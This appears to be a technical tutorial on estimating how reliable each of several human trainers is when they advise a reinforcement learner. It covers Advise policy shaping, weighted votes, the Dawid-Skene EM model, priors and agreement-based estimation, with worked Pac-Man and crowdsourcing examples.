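# Estimating how reliable each trainer is when several people advise one reinforcement learner

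## The problem of weighing several trainers without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent takes an *action* in its current *state*, then receives a numerical *reward* and enters a new state. Much of the research on human advice uses a small version of Pac-Man, in which a state consists of the positions of Pac-Man, the ghost and the remaining food on a five-by-five grid, and the actions are the four directions. The agent earns 10 points for eating a pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and loses 500 for meeting the ghost and 1 for every step. A *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

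The reward for a single step is a poor guide to whether the step was wise, since a move towards a pellet may also be a move towards the ghost. Many agents therefore learn *action values*. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. An agent with the true values would need no advice, but it has only estimates, which start as little more than guesses and improve as it receives rewards.

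People who understand the task can shorten this process, but experts are scarce and expensive. Researchers have therefore tried pooling the advice of several *trainers*, people of mixed skill who advise or judge the agent. Practitioners often skip the question of which trainers to trust. Language model developers, for example, train their models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major papers on that method, most of which gave no figures for how well those people agreed with one another.

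### Three kinds of advice

In the simplest form of advice, the trainer watches the agent take an action in a state and answers "right" or "wrong", so each answer judges a *state-action pair*. Silence can also be weak evidence that an action was wrong, if the trainer usually rewards correct actions and usually says nothing about mistakes. Trainers behaved this way in 125 of 227 sessions in the user studies by Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), reported in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*.

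A trainer can instead recommend an action before the agent moves. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) studied this arrangement in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, with other artificial agents as the trainers. It is harder for the trainer, who must know the best action rather than just recognise a bad one, and *CueLearner* (2025) gives this difficulty as a reason for preferring simpler multiple-choice feedback.

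The third kind of advice is a comparison, in which the trainer picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. The agent's designers then fit a reward function to many such choices. Each choice covers a whole run of actions, so it does not show directly which of them the trainer liked. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons, and in its model a trainer errs more often when the two behaviours are close in quality. The basic results are easiest to see with right-or-wrong verdicts, which have the simplest arithmetic.

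### One trainer of known reliability

Early methods converted "right" and "wrong" into extra reward, say +1 and −1, which left the designer to guess how large the bonus should be. In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed to treat the verdicts as evidence about which action is best and to adjust the policy directly. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number about the trainer: the *reliability* C, the probability that the trainer's answer is correct. (They call it consistency, a name that causes some trouble.)

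Suppose the trainer says "right" about an action. If the action really is the best one, that answer had probability C; if it is not, the answer was a mistake and had probability 1 − C. By Bayes' rule the odds that the action is best go up by the factor C/(1 − C). A "wrong" divides the odds by the same factor. After several verdicts on the same state-action pair only the surplus matters, so with Δ standing for the number of "right" answers minus the number of "wrong" ones, the feedback multiplies the odds by

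$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta}.$$

The agent has evidence of its own as well. Griffith and colleagues used a form of learning that keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value instead of a single estimate. By drawing repeatedly from these distributions and counting how often each action comes out on top, the agent gets a probability that each action is best. Those probabilities are its own policy, $\pi_R$. Advise multiplies the two sources together and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

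$$\pi(s,a) \propto \pi_R(s,a)\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta(s,a)}.$$

Suppose the agent's own policy assigns probabilities of 0.2 to left, 0.5 to right, 0.2 to up and 0.1 to down. A trainer with C = 0.8 has called left correct once and has not commented on the other actions. This feedback multiplies left's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8. The other three actions still have a combined weight of 0.8, so left's probability rises to 0.5. If the trainer called left correct a second time, its probability would rise to 0.8.

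The calculation assumes that each state has exactly one best action. Griffith and colleagues defended this assumption to referees on NeurIPS's *Policy Shaping* review page, saying that it extracts more from each answer because a yes to one action is also a no to the others. To keep the assumption true in their experiments, they put a small penalty on any second action that was equally good. The product also assumes that $\pi_R$ accurately represents the agent's uncertainty. This was not quite true of their learner, which settled on its conclusions too quickly, so they tuned an exploration parameter by hand to compensate. The formula has no safeguard to stop an agent that is too sure of a wrong action from overriding a good trainer.

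A wrong estimate of C can also slow or harm learning. Griffith and colleagues simulated a trainer who was correct 80 per cent of the time and gave Advise an estimate of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55. With 0.55, the agent learned hardly faster than without a trainer. The overestimate of 1.0 sped up learning in their two games, but they warn that in general an overestimate can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

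### Several trainers, and what each vote is worth

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise to several trainers by giving each one a separate C and multiplying their factors together. This is sound if the trainers' errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one trainer's error gives no information about another's.

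Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote. Each "right" adds log(C/(1 − C)) to the case for an action, and each "wrong" subtracts it. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982, before it was used in reinforcement learning. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state that if people judge independently and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, no way of combining their votes is right more often than a weighted majority with these log-odds as weights. Each person's weight depends only on their own reliability, so it does not change when others join or leave.

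For example, three trainers might have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first says an action is right and the other two say it is wrong. The first trainer's factor is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the others has a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds in favour of the first are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so the first trainer is right with probability 0.8. In logarithms, the first trainer has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so it would take six trainers at 0.6, all on the other side, to outweigh the first. A majority vote among the three would be correct about 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 90 per cent from asking the best trainer alone.

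Weaker trainers can still help. Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group of five in which two people are each right 90 per cent of the time and three are each right 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than following either of the best two alone, but the weighted vote is right 92.7 per cent of the time. Under the weighted vote, the group follows the two strong members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they do not.

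A trainer at C = 0.5 has weight log 1 = 0. The answers are coin flips and the rule ignores them. Below 0.5 the weight turns negative, so the rule counts a "wrong" from that trainer as a point in the action's favour. A trainer at 0.2 gets exactly the weight of a trainer at 0.8 with the sign reversed, and is just as useful. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, put a number on usefulness. They show that the probability of a wrong group decision is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where

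$$\Phi = \sum_n \left(C_n - \tfrac12\right)\log\frac{C_n}{1-C_n}.$$

Each trainer contributes one term to the sum. The term is zero at a reliability of 0.5 and about 0.42 at either 0.2 or 0.8. It is 0.04 at 0.6 and 0.88 at 0.9, so one trainer at 0.9 adds about as much to the sum as 22 trainers at 0.6.

Yamagata and colleagues saw the same symmetry in simulation, where Pac-Man agents with a single trainer of reliability 0.2 learned about as fast as agents with one of reliability 0.8. The symmetry holds only for questions with two answers. If a trainer recommends one of four actions and is always wrong, the learner can rule out that action but still has three to choose from.

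The symmetry also doesn't help an agent that has the wrong value of C. If the agent assumes 0.8 and the true value is 0.2, each answer shifts the odds by a factor of four, usually in the wrong direction. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) fixed the assumed value at 0.8 while varying the real one, and agents using the fixed value did poorly wherever the two differed. Agents that estimated C from the feedback coped across the whole range, but when the real value was 0.8, the agent with the fixed value did best.

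### Two unknowns

Outside a simulation, a trainer's exact reliability is rarely known. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, call it highly unrealistic to assume that anyone knows each adviser's competence exactly. The agent knows neither the correct action in each state nor the reliability of each trainer, though either would be easy to find given the other.

When the correct actions are known, a trainer's reliability can be estimated by counting. Berend and Kontorovich treat this case, in which a trainer who gets k of m questions right has an estimated reliability of k/m. Eighty correct answers out of a hundred give an estimate of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.04. Small samples need care, because a trainer who gets five out of five right has an estimated reliability of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. Asking more questions solves this problem.

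When the trainers' reliabilities are known, a weighted vote gives the most probable correct action, but calculating those reliabilities directly requires knowing the correct actions. When neither is known, the usual approach is the Dawid-Skene model, which treats the correct answers as *latent truths*, variables in the model that are never observed, and estimates them jointly with the trainers' error rates. A reinforcement learner must also keep revising both estimates while its own policy is changing.

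Checking whether a trainer gives the same answer to a repeated question requires no answer key, but it measures only self-consistency, and a self-consistent trainer can still be wrong. In the Advise papers, "consistency" means agreement with the best policy, which is accuracy. Griffith and colleagues could treat self-consistency and accuracy as the same because they assumed that the trainer knows the right answer and that errors arise on the way to the agent. Loftin and colleagues instead define error as a departure from the trainer's own target policy, so a trainer who faithfully teaches a bad policy makes no errors under their definition.

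In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues built a simulated trainer from a policy that always won at Pac-Man. It marked every departure from that policy as wrong, including moves that belonged to other winning strategies. They compared it with 26 human volunteers judging the same moves. On one board, agents averaged 426 points over their training with no trainer, 444 with the simulated one and 462 with the humans; on another, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The simulated trainer never contradicted itself, but Cederborg and colleagues suggest that agents probably scored higher with the humans because the humans did not discourage other ways of winning.

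They also point out that someone who misjudges a state-action pair once will probably misjudge it again. Advise, however, treats every verdict as independent evidence. With C set to 0.7, as in their experiment, five "right" answers from one person about one move raise the odds that the move is right from even to about 69 to 1. If those five answers are one opinion repeated, the odds should be 7 to 3.

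### What the data can determine

More feedback does not always reveal how reliable each trainer is. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. If it is not identifiable, two or more values fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot show which is correct.

Suppose two trainers judge an endless list of actions, half of which are right, and the only data are their verdicts. They agree 58 per cent of the time. Reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would produce that figure, because both trainers would be right on 54 per cent of the actions and both wrong on 4 per cent. The figure would be the same if the two reliabilities were swapped, if both were 0.7, or if one trainer were flawless and the other had a reliability of 0.58. The reliabilities therefore can't be determined from the verdicts, even though the rate of agreement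 is known very precisely.

With comparisons, the ambiguity can be narrower but still serious. Hosseini and colleagues give each trainer a coefficient that is positive if the trainer follows the shared reward and negative if the trainer opposes it. They find that, under certain conditions on the data and with the scale fixed, comparisons determine everything except a harmless constant added to the reward and a single overall sign. The sign remains unknown because reversing the reward and every trainer's coefficient together leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. An agent that learns with the wrong sign will do the opposite of what was wanted.

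The agent can take the place of the second trainer, since its Q-values also yield verdicts, but early in training many of these are wrong. If the agent is right on 60 per cent of the items and grades a trainer by how often they agree, a trainer who is right on 90 per cent gets a score of 0.58, barely better than chance. A trainer who really was that poor would get the same score from a flawless agent. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that the system's operator should investigate a low estimate, since the fault may lie with the trainer or with how the operator set up the agent's task, including its reward function. The operator would need to retrain or replace the trainer in the first case and repair the agent in the second. Unlike a second trainer, the agent also receives rewards from its environment, but it is an open question when these are enough to distinguish the trainer's mistakes from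 the agent's own.

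## Fitting a Dawid-Skene model to right-or-wrong feedback

Even without the agent's rewards, the trainers' verdicts contain some evidence about reliability. If there are at least three trainers and most are better than chance, a good trainer tends to agree with the others more often than a careless one does. The standard way to estimate reliability from this pattern came from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating clinicians' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Its data came from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated each form once.

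The Dawid-Skene model treats each patient's true category as latent, and each anaesthetist has fixed probabilities of giving each rating to patients of each category. It also assumes that the anaesthetists' errors are conditionally independent.

In *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) refitted the 1979 data with current software. Most of the wrong ratings were off by one point on the scale, and the model assigned all but a handful of patients to one category with near certainty. That certainty depends on the independence assumption, which is doubtful for three readings of the same form by the same person.

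Machine learning researchers were slow to adopt the Dawid-Skene model. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) traces its adoption to a 1995 project in which people marked volcanoes on satellite images of Venus.

### One number per trainer or a full table

The model describes each trainer by a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the trainer gives each answer for each possible truth. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the table has two free numbers, which Raykar and colleagues call by their medical names. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the trainer says "right" when the action is right, and *specificity* is the probability that the trainer says "wrong" when the action is wrong.

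Let p be the proportion of items for which the truth is "right", and let $\theta_n(y\mid z)$ be the probability that trainer n answers y when the truth is z. The probability of all the verdicts together, called the *likelihood*, is

$$L=\prod_i\left[\,p\prod_n\theta_n(y_{in}\mid\text{right})+(1-p)\prod_n\theta_n(y_{in}\mid\text{wrong})\right].$$

For each item i, the bracket sums the probability of the verdicts over the two possible truths. The products inside it include only the trainers who judged that item, so trainers may skip items. Fitting the model means finding the p and the tables that maximize L.

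A simpler version gives each trainer a single reliability C, the same whether the truth is "right" or "wrong". *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) calls this the one-coin model. With two possible answers, it has only one fewer number to estimate per trainer than the full table. If trainers instead recommend one of four actions, the full table has twelve free numbers per trainer and the one-coin model has one. An intermediate version gives each trainer one accuracy for each true category. Pullin and colleagues find it much easier to fit than the full table, though it can misjudge trainers who are very inaccurate or hostile.

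The full table's extra parameters are worth estimating when a trainer favours one answer. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give the example of a person who picks the same answer 90 per cent of the time whatever the truth is. The two rows of that person's full table are identical, so their answers cancel out of the calculation. With a single C, the person's estimated accuracy depends on which items they happened to judge. If 80 per cent of the actions were right, someone who says "right" 90 per cent of the time regardless would be correct 74 per cent of the time. The one-coin model would then nearly triple the odds that an action was right after each "right" from this person, although the answer carries no information.

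Milder bias matters too. Suppose a lenient trainer approves 95 per cent of right actions and 60 per cent of wrong ones. A "right" from this trainer should multiply the odds that the action is right by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a "wrong" should divide them by eight. If half the actions are right, the one-coin model has C = 0.675, so it multiplies the odds by about 2.1 for a "right" and divides them by the same factor for a "wrong".

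Using such tables to weigh people's answers can overturn a majority vote. In a worked example by Passonneau and Carpenter, one category covers 20 per cent of the items, so its odds start at 1 to 4 for any item. Two of three people choose it for a particular item, and their answers multiply its odds by 1.9 and 2.2. The third person, who rarely fails to recognise that category, chooses the other one, which divides the odds by eight. The category that won the vote ends up with a probability of 0.11.

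### From patients to state-action pairs

In reinforcement learning, the item is a state-action pair and the latent truth is whether that action is the best one in that state. The trainers take the place of the anaesthetists. However, Advise's assumption of a single best action links the truths that belong to the same state. It is therefore easier to treat the state as the unit and ask which of its actions is best. The rule for several trainers still applies, except that every $C_n$ is now an unknown:

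$$P(a\text{ is best in }s)\;\propto\;P_0(a\mid s)\prod_n\left(\frac{C_n}{1-C_n}\right)^{\Delta_n(s,a)}.$$

The surplus $\Delta_n$ is counted separately for each trainer. The starting probabilities $P_0$ can be equal for all actions or come from the agent's policy.

Because the model assumes that exactly one action is correct, a "right" is more informative than a "wrong". With four equally likely actions and a trainer at C = 0.8, one "right" raises an action's probability from 0.25 to 0.57, while one "wrong" lowers it to 0.08 and raises each of the other three only to 0.31. The same assumption causes errors when two actions are equally good, because a flawless trainer will approve both and the model will count one of those approvals as a mistake.

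### Expectation-maximisation on 100 pairs

Three trainers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, have true reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. They all judge the same 100 state-action pairs. Each pair comes from a different state with two possible actions, and half the judged actions are right. If the verdicts exactly match the expected proportions, all three trainers agree on 39 pairs. Ana is the only dissenter on 15 pairs, Ben on 19 and Cleo on 27.

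Grading each trainer against the majority's answer gives Ana 0.85, Ben 0.81 and Cleo 0.73. These grades are too high for the two weaker trainers, because their own answers count towards the majority. The majority is also right on 83.4 per cent of pairs, which is worse than Ana alone.

*Expectation-maximisation* (EM), the method Dawid and Skene used, replaces the fixed answer key with probabilities and keeps revising it. The expectation step computes the probability $\mu_i$ that the action in item i is right, using the current reliabilities. The maximisation step then re-grades each trainer by the expected share of correct answers. With $y_{in}=1$ for "right" and 0 for "wrong", and $m_n$ for the number of answers from trainer n, the new reliability is

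$$C_n=\frac{1}{m_n}\sum_i\left[\mu_i\,y_{in}+(1-\mu_i)(1-y_{in})\right].$$

Suppose all three trainers start with an estimated reliability of 0.7. When they agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.927. When one dissents, that trainer's verdict cancels one of the other two, so the probability that the majority is right is 0.7.

Ana earns 0.927 of a correct answer for each of the 39 unanimous pairs, 0.3 for each of the 15 on which she stood alone, and 0.7 for each of the other 46, so her new grade is 72.9 out of 100. The same calculation gives Ben 71.3 and Cleo 68.1. The grades differ only because some trainers stood alone more often than others. Because of these differences, a dissent by Ana counts for slightly more than a dissent by Cleo in the next round.

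| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

At the limit, the majority is right with probability 0.93 when Cleo is outvoted and 0.85 when Ben is, but only 0.28 when Ana is. The model's answer therefore always matches Ana's and is right on 90 per cent of the pairs. Ben and Cleo do not change the final answers in this example, but without them we could not tell from the verdicts that Ana is the one to follow.

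Raykar and colleagues tested a version of this method that also learned from features of the images. They simulated radiologists judging 2,115 suspicious regions on mammograms, each of which a biopsy had identified as malignant or benign. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random malignant region above a random benign one. With two experts and three novices, EM scored 0.991 and majority voting 0.962. With one expert and seven novices, the scores were 0.967 and 0.872, so EM's advantage was larger when novices made up a greater share of the voters. The simulated radiologists made independent errors, as the model assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, EM scored 0.944 and majority voting 0.937.

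### Starting values and stopping rules

Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure", and it is slow in this example. Ana's estimate takes roughly a hundred rounds to come within 0.01 of its limit. A program that stops once no reliability changes by more than 0.005 would finish after eight rounds, with Ana at 0.81. At that point Ben and Cleo together still outweigh her, so the model's answers match the majority vote. It is safer to use a much tighter tolerance and also check that the answers have stopped changing.

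*Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) speeds up the process by rounding: after each expectation step, it keeps only the most probable truth for each item and discards the probabilities. On standard data sets this was up to about eight times faster than the original method, with similar accuracy. On the 100 pairs it would do badly. It begins with the majority's answers, and the resulting grades of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.73 reproduce those answers, so the procedure stops at once. Ordinary EM can move away from the majority because it keeps the small uncertainties that rounding removes. The paper also proposes a hybrid of the two methods, to combine the speed of rounding with the better fit of ordinary EM.

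If every trainer's grade starts at 0.5 and both answers are equally likely to be true, every item gets a probability of 0.5 and the grades never change. Yamagata and colleagues start at 0.5, but in their method the agent's policy usually favours some actions, which breaks the tie. Raykar and colleagues start from the share of trainers who gave each answer, which is a sensible default if most trainers are better than chance.

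EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, so if the likelihood falls, the code has a bug. But EM can settle on a *local optimum*, a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than some distant one. The usual remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. If different starting points lead to clearly different reliabilities, at least some runs stopped in the wrong place or too early.

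Restarts don't help with the reversed solution, because by symmetry it fits the verdicts exactly as well as the correct one. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all start at 0.3, EM takes them to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 and reverses every inferred truth. The operator can spot the reversal if most trainers come out below 0.5, or if the inferred truths contradict most of the unanimous verdicts. The operator can then flip everything back, but only by assuming that most of the trainers are trying to help and know something about the task. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that when too many people are adversarial, the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies".

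### Sparse data and priors

With few verdicts, EM often produces reliabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge only ten pairs. They are unanimous on four, and Ana disagrees with the other two on one, Ben on two and Cleo on three. These proportions are close to those in the larger example, but the likelihood is highest when Ana has a reliability of 1, which means no number of other trainers could outvote her.

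The effect is more extreme if the model is fitted to one state-action pair at a time. Suppose the agent gives an action a probability of 0.6 of being the better of two, and a trainer labels it right once. Starting from C = 0.5, each round of EM multiplies the odds C/(1 − C) by 1.5, so after ten rounds this single verdict has raised C to 0.98. If the agent had given the action a probability of 0.4, C would have fallen toward 0.

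Yamagata and colleagues fit C separately for each pair, as did *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019), and average the results. If most pairs have one verdict and EM runs long enough, that average is little more than how often the trainer agrees with the agent. Erskine and colleagues instead sum the expected right and wrong answers over all pairs and estimate C from the totals, which is much less fragile.

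A *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what is plausible before any verdicts arrive, also keeps the estimates away from the extremes. Raykar and colleagues put a beta distribution on each sensitivity and specificity. For a single reliability with a Beta(a, b) prior, the maximisation step becomes

$$C_n=\frac{a-1+\text{expected correct answers}}{a+b-2+m_n}.$$

The prior acts as if the trainer had already given a − 1 correct answers and b − 1 wrong ones. As long as both numbers are above zero, the estimate cannot reach 0 or 1. An operator can give a known expert a more favourable prior than a stranger. If the priors lean towards reliabilities above 0.5, the correct solution usually scores higher than the one with right and wrong swapped.

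The strength of the prior is a matter of judgement. By default, the software by Pullin and colleagues assumes the equivalent of eight earlier answers, 60 per cent of them correct, for each row of a trainer's table. Erskine and colleagues use Beta(90, 10) for every trainer, equivalent to about a hundred earlier answers, 90 per cent of them correct. One of their simulated trainers is right only 30 per cent of the time. Even if the agent knew the correct answer every time, its mean estimate of that trainer's reliability would stay above 0.5 until the trainer had given 200 answers. With the weaker prior, it would take four answers. Such a confident prior makes sense for a team of vetted specialists, but with anonymous volunteers it would let a hostile trainer do damage for a long time.

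A weak prior can also dominate a full table when some categories are rare. In the refitted anaesthetists' data, the rarest category contains about 7 per cent of the 45 patients, or three people. The four anaesthetists who rated each form once therefore supplied about three answers each for that row of their tables. The prior has the weight of eight answers, so the estimates in that row mostly reflect the software's built-in assumptions.

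### How many answers are enough

The 100 pairs fell in exactly the expected proportions, which real verdicts would not do. If the truths were known, 100 verdicts would give Ana's reliability with a standard error of 0.03. When the truths are unknown, the standard error is about 0.24, and in many samples the estimate would reach 1. The estimate is this imprecise because it depends on comparing Ana with two weak trainers who agree with each other on only 54 per cent of the pairs. Matching the precision possible with known truths would take about 6,400 pairs, though more reliable colleagues would reduce that number considerably.

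How well the model can estimate a trainer's reliability depends on the number of pairs that the trainer shares with others. When both truths are equally likely, a pair with only one verdict gives no information about the trainer, because the probability of "right" is one half whatever C is. A trainer who has judged 500 actions that nobody else judged therefore still has no estimate beyond the prior. But trainers don't all have to judge every pair. Raykar and colleagues also fitted judgements from 164 online workers on 800 language questions, with ten answers per question. About 94 per cent of the possible answers were missing, and EM still recovered the truths more accurately than majority voting. Labels are often much scarcer. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (Liu and Wang, 2019) reports that the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures had roughly two to five human labels per image.

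With so little data, it helps to track how uncertain each reliability is. EM returns a *point estimate*, a single best value for each C, and computes the truths as if those values were exact. A full Bayesian treatment gives a *posterior*, a distribution over the values of C that are plausible given the verdicts. Pullin and colleagues recommend computing the posterior by random sampling for most data sets, and using point estimates when the data set is very large or there are many models to fit.

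Random sampling is slow for an agent that must update while it acts. Erskine and colleagues use *variational inference*, which searches for the best approximation to the posterior within a simpler family of distributions. Each trainer's vote is weighted by the average of log(C/(1 − C)) over the plausible values of C. With a flat prior, a trainer with five correct answers out of five gets a weight of 2.28 instead of the infinite weight given by the point estimate. This is the same weight as for a trainer whose reliability is known to be 0.91. Variational inference tends to be overconfident because it treats the truths and the reliabilities as independent given the verdicts, although an error in one leads to errors in the other.

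### Items chosen by a learning agent

Dawid and Skene had a fixed set of patients and several ratings of each. A reinforcement learner has many more items and far fewer verdicts on most of them. Five-by-five Pac-Man with two pellets and a ghost that can face four ways has up to 10,000 states and 40,000 state-action pairs. Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers who each commented on a fifth of the agent's moves, so about half of all moves would have received at most one comment. Sharing one C across all states still allows the trainers' reliabilities to be estimated, but whether a particular action is right in a particular state may stay uncertain long after those reliabilities are clear.

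The model also assumes that the items are a random sample from a fixed population, but the agent's policy determines which states and actions the trainers see, and the policy changes as the agent learns. The person who says "right" to nine actions in ten regardless of merit is correct 30 per cent of the time when the agent chooses at random among four actions and a quarter of its moves are right. Once 90 per cent of the moves are right, the same person is correct 82 per cent of the time. A model with a single C would treat this trainer first as an adversary and later as an expert, although the trainer's behaviour never changed and the answers never contained any information.

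A full confusion matrix avoids this problem because its two rows don't depend on how many of the agent's moves are right. The model must still let the proportion p change over time. Yamagata et al. and Erskine et al. both use a single C, but their simulated trainers were equally accurate on right and wrong actions, so the problem could not arise in their experiments. Real trainers who are generous with praise would be a harder test.

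A full matrix doesn't help if a trainer's accuracy varies from state to state. Suppose a trainer is right 90 per cent of the time on an open board and 60 per cent of the time near the ghost. If the agent spends half its time near the ghost at first and a tenth of it later on, the trainer's average reliability rises from 75 to 87 per cent. Both figures are too high for moves near the ghost, where mistakes do the most harm. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) addresses a related weakness by giving each item its own difficulty. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states. This would reveal a trainer who is unreliable only in certain situations, but each estimate would rest on even fewer verdicts.

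## Estimating reliability from how often trainers agree

EM takes about a hundred rounds to converge on an estimate of Ana's reliability. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a few lines of algebra can calculate reliabilities more quickly from how often pairs of trainers agree. The algebra also makes it easier to see when the verdicts alone determine the reliabilities.

### The agreement identity

Both the trainers' answers and the truth can be coded as +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong". A correct answer then equals the truth, and a mistaken answer equals the truth times −1. Multiplying two trainers' answers about the same item cancels the truth, because it appears twice and its square is always 1. The product is +1 if the trainers agree and −1 if they disagree.

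Let $m_n = 2C_n - 1$, the probability that trainer n is right minus the probability that trainer n is wrong. (From here on, $m_n$ is this margin and not a number of answers.) It is 1 for a flawless trainer, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If two trainers' errors are independent, the average product of their answers is

$$q_{12} = m_1 m_2.$$

If two trainers agree 58 per cent of the time and disagree 42 per cent, q = 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, derive the identity for the case where half the actions are right. It holds for any mix of right and wrong actions if each trainer has a single C, but the mix matters if a trainer's accuracy differs between right and wrong actions.

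The agreement rate between two trainers gives one equation with two unknowns, which is why many different pairs of reliabilities could explain the pair with 58 per cent agreement. Adding trainers who guess doesn't help. Bonald and Combes show that if all the other trainers guess, the whole pattern of verdicts depends on the two informative trainers only through the product of their margins.

A third informative trainer solves the problem. Multiplying $q_{12}$ by $q_{13}$ gives $m_1^2 m_2 m_3$, and the last two factors are $q_{23}$, so

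$$m_1^2 = \frac{q_{12}\,q_{13}}{q_{23}}.$$

Ana and Ben agree on 66 of the 100 pairs, Ana and Cleo on 58, and Ben and Cleo on 54. The three values of q are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Ana's squared margin is 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so her margin is 0.8 and her reliability is 0.9. The same formula gives margins of 0.4 for Ben and 0.2 for Cleo, so their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. EM slowly approached these same values. The two methods give the same answer here because three agreement rates and three unknowns allow an exact fit, and no other fit can have a higher likelihood.

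The formula uses only pairs of trainers, so the three don't all have to judge the same item, which helps when feedback is sparse. If each trainer comments on a random fifth of the agent's moves, two given trainers both comment on 4 per cent of moves, but all three comment on only 0.8 per cent. Once one trainer's margin is known, the margin of any other trainer who has judged enough of the same items can be estimated by division.

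It still matters which trainers share items. Suppose four trainers form a ring, in which each shares items with two neighbours but not with the trainer opposite. This gives four equations in four unknowns, but doubling the margins of the first and third trainers and halving those of the other two leaves every product unchanged. If two opposite trainers also share some items, the ring contains a triangle and this ambiguity disappears.

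Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, extend the formula to questions with k possible answers, where each trainer's wrong answers are spread evenly. The margin becomes C − 1/k, the excess over guessing, and the agreement rate is

$$\frac1k + \frac{k}{k-1}\left(C_1-\frac1k\right)\left(C_2-\frac1k\right).$$

Two trainers with reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.65 who each recommend one of four actions would agree 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for two trainers who guess at random.

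### Why weak trainers make the estimates unstable

The formula for Ana divides by $q_{23}$, which measures how far Ben and Cleo's agreement exceeds chance. This number is small because Ben and Cleo are both weak trainers. In a sample of 100, chance alone would typically move their count of agreements by about five. If they agreed on 59 pairs instead of 54 and nothing else changed, Ana's estimated reliability would fall to 0.77. If they agreed on 52, it would rise to 1.07, which is impossible because reliability can't exceed 1. At 50 the formula divides by zero, and below 50 it requires the square root of a negative number.

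In this example, the reliability estimate is least precise for Ana, the best trainer. Its standard error is 0.24, compared with about 0.13 for Ben and 0.08 for Cleo. Cleo's estimate is the most precise because it depends on a comparison between Ana and Ben, who agree often enough to keep the formula's denominator from being too small.

Bonald and Combes prove that no method can avoid this difficulty. For each trainer, take the geometric mean of the margins of their best two colleagues, and let a be the lowest of these means. For Ana, the mean is √(0.4 × 0.2), or 0.28. When a is small, the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows at least as fast as 1/a⁴, so halving a means sixteen times as many items. If each trainer answers only a fifth of the time, the number needed is 25 times as high as with complete answers, because only shared items count.

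Their own method, Triangular Estimation, comes close to this limit. To estimate a trainer's reliability, it finds the two other trainers whose answers are most strongly related to each other, whether by agreement or by disagreement, and uses that pair in the formula. This keeps trainers who guess out of the denominator. The method stores only two running totals for each pair of trainers, so it can process answers as they arrive.

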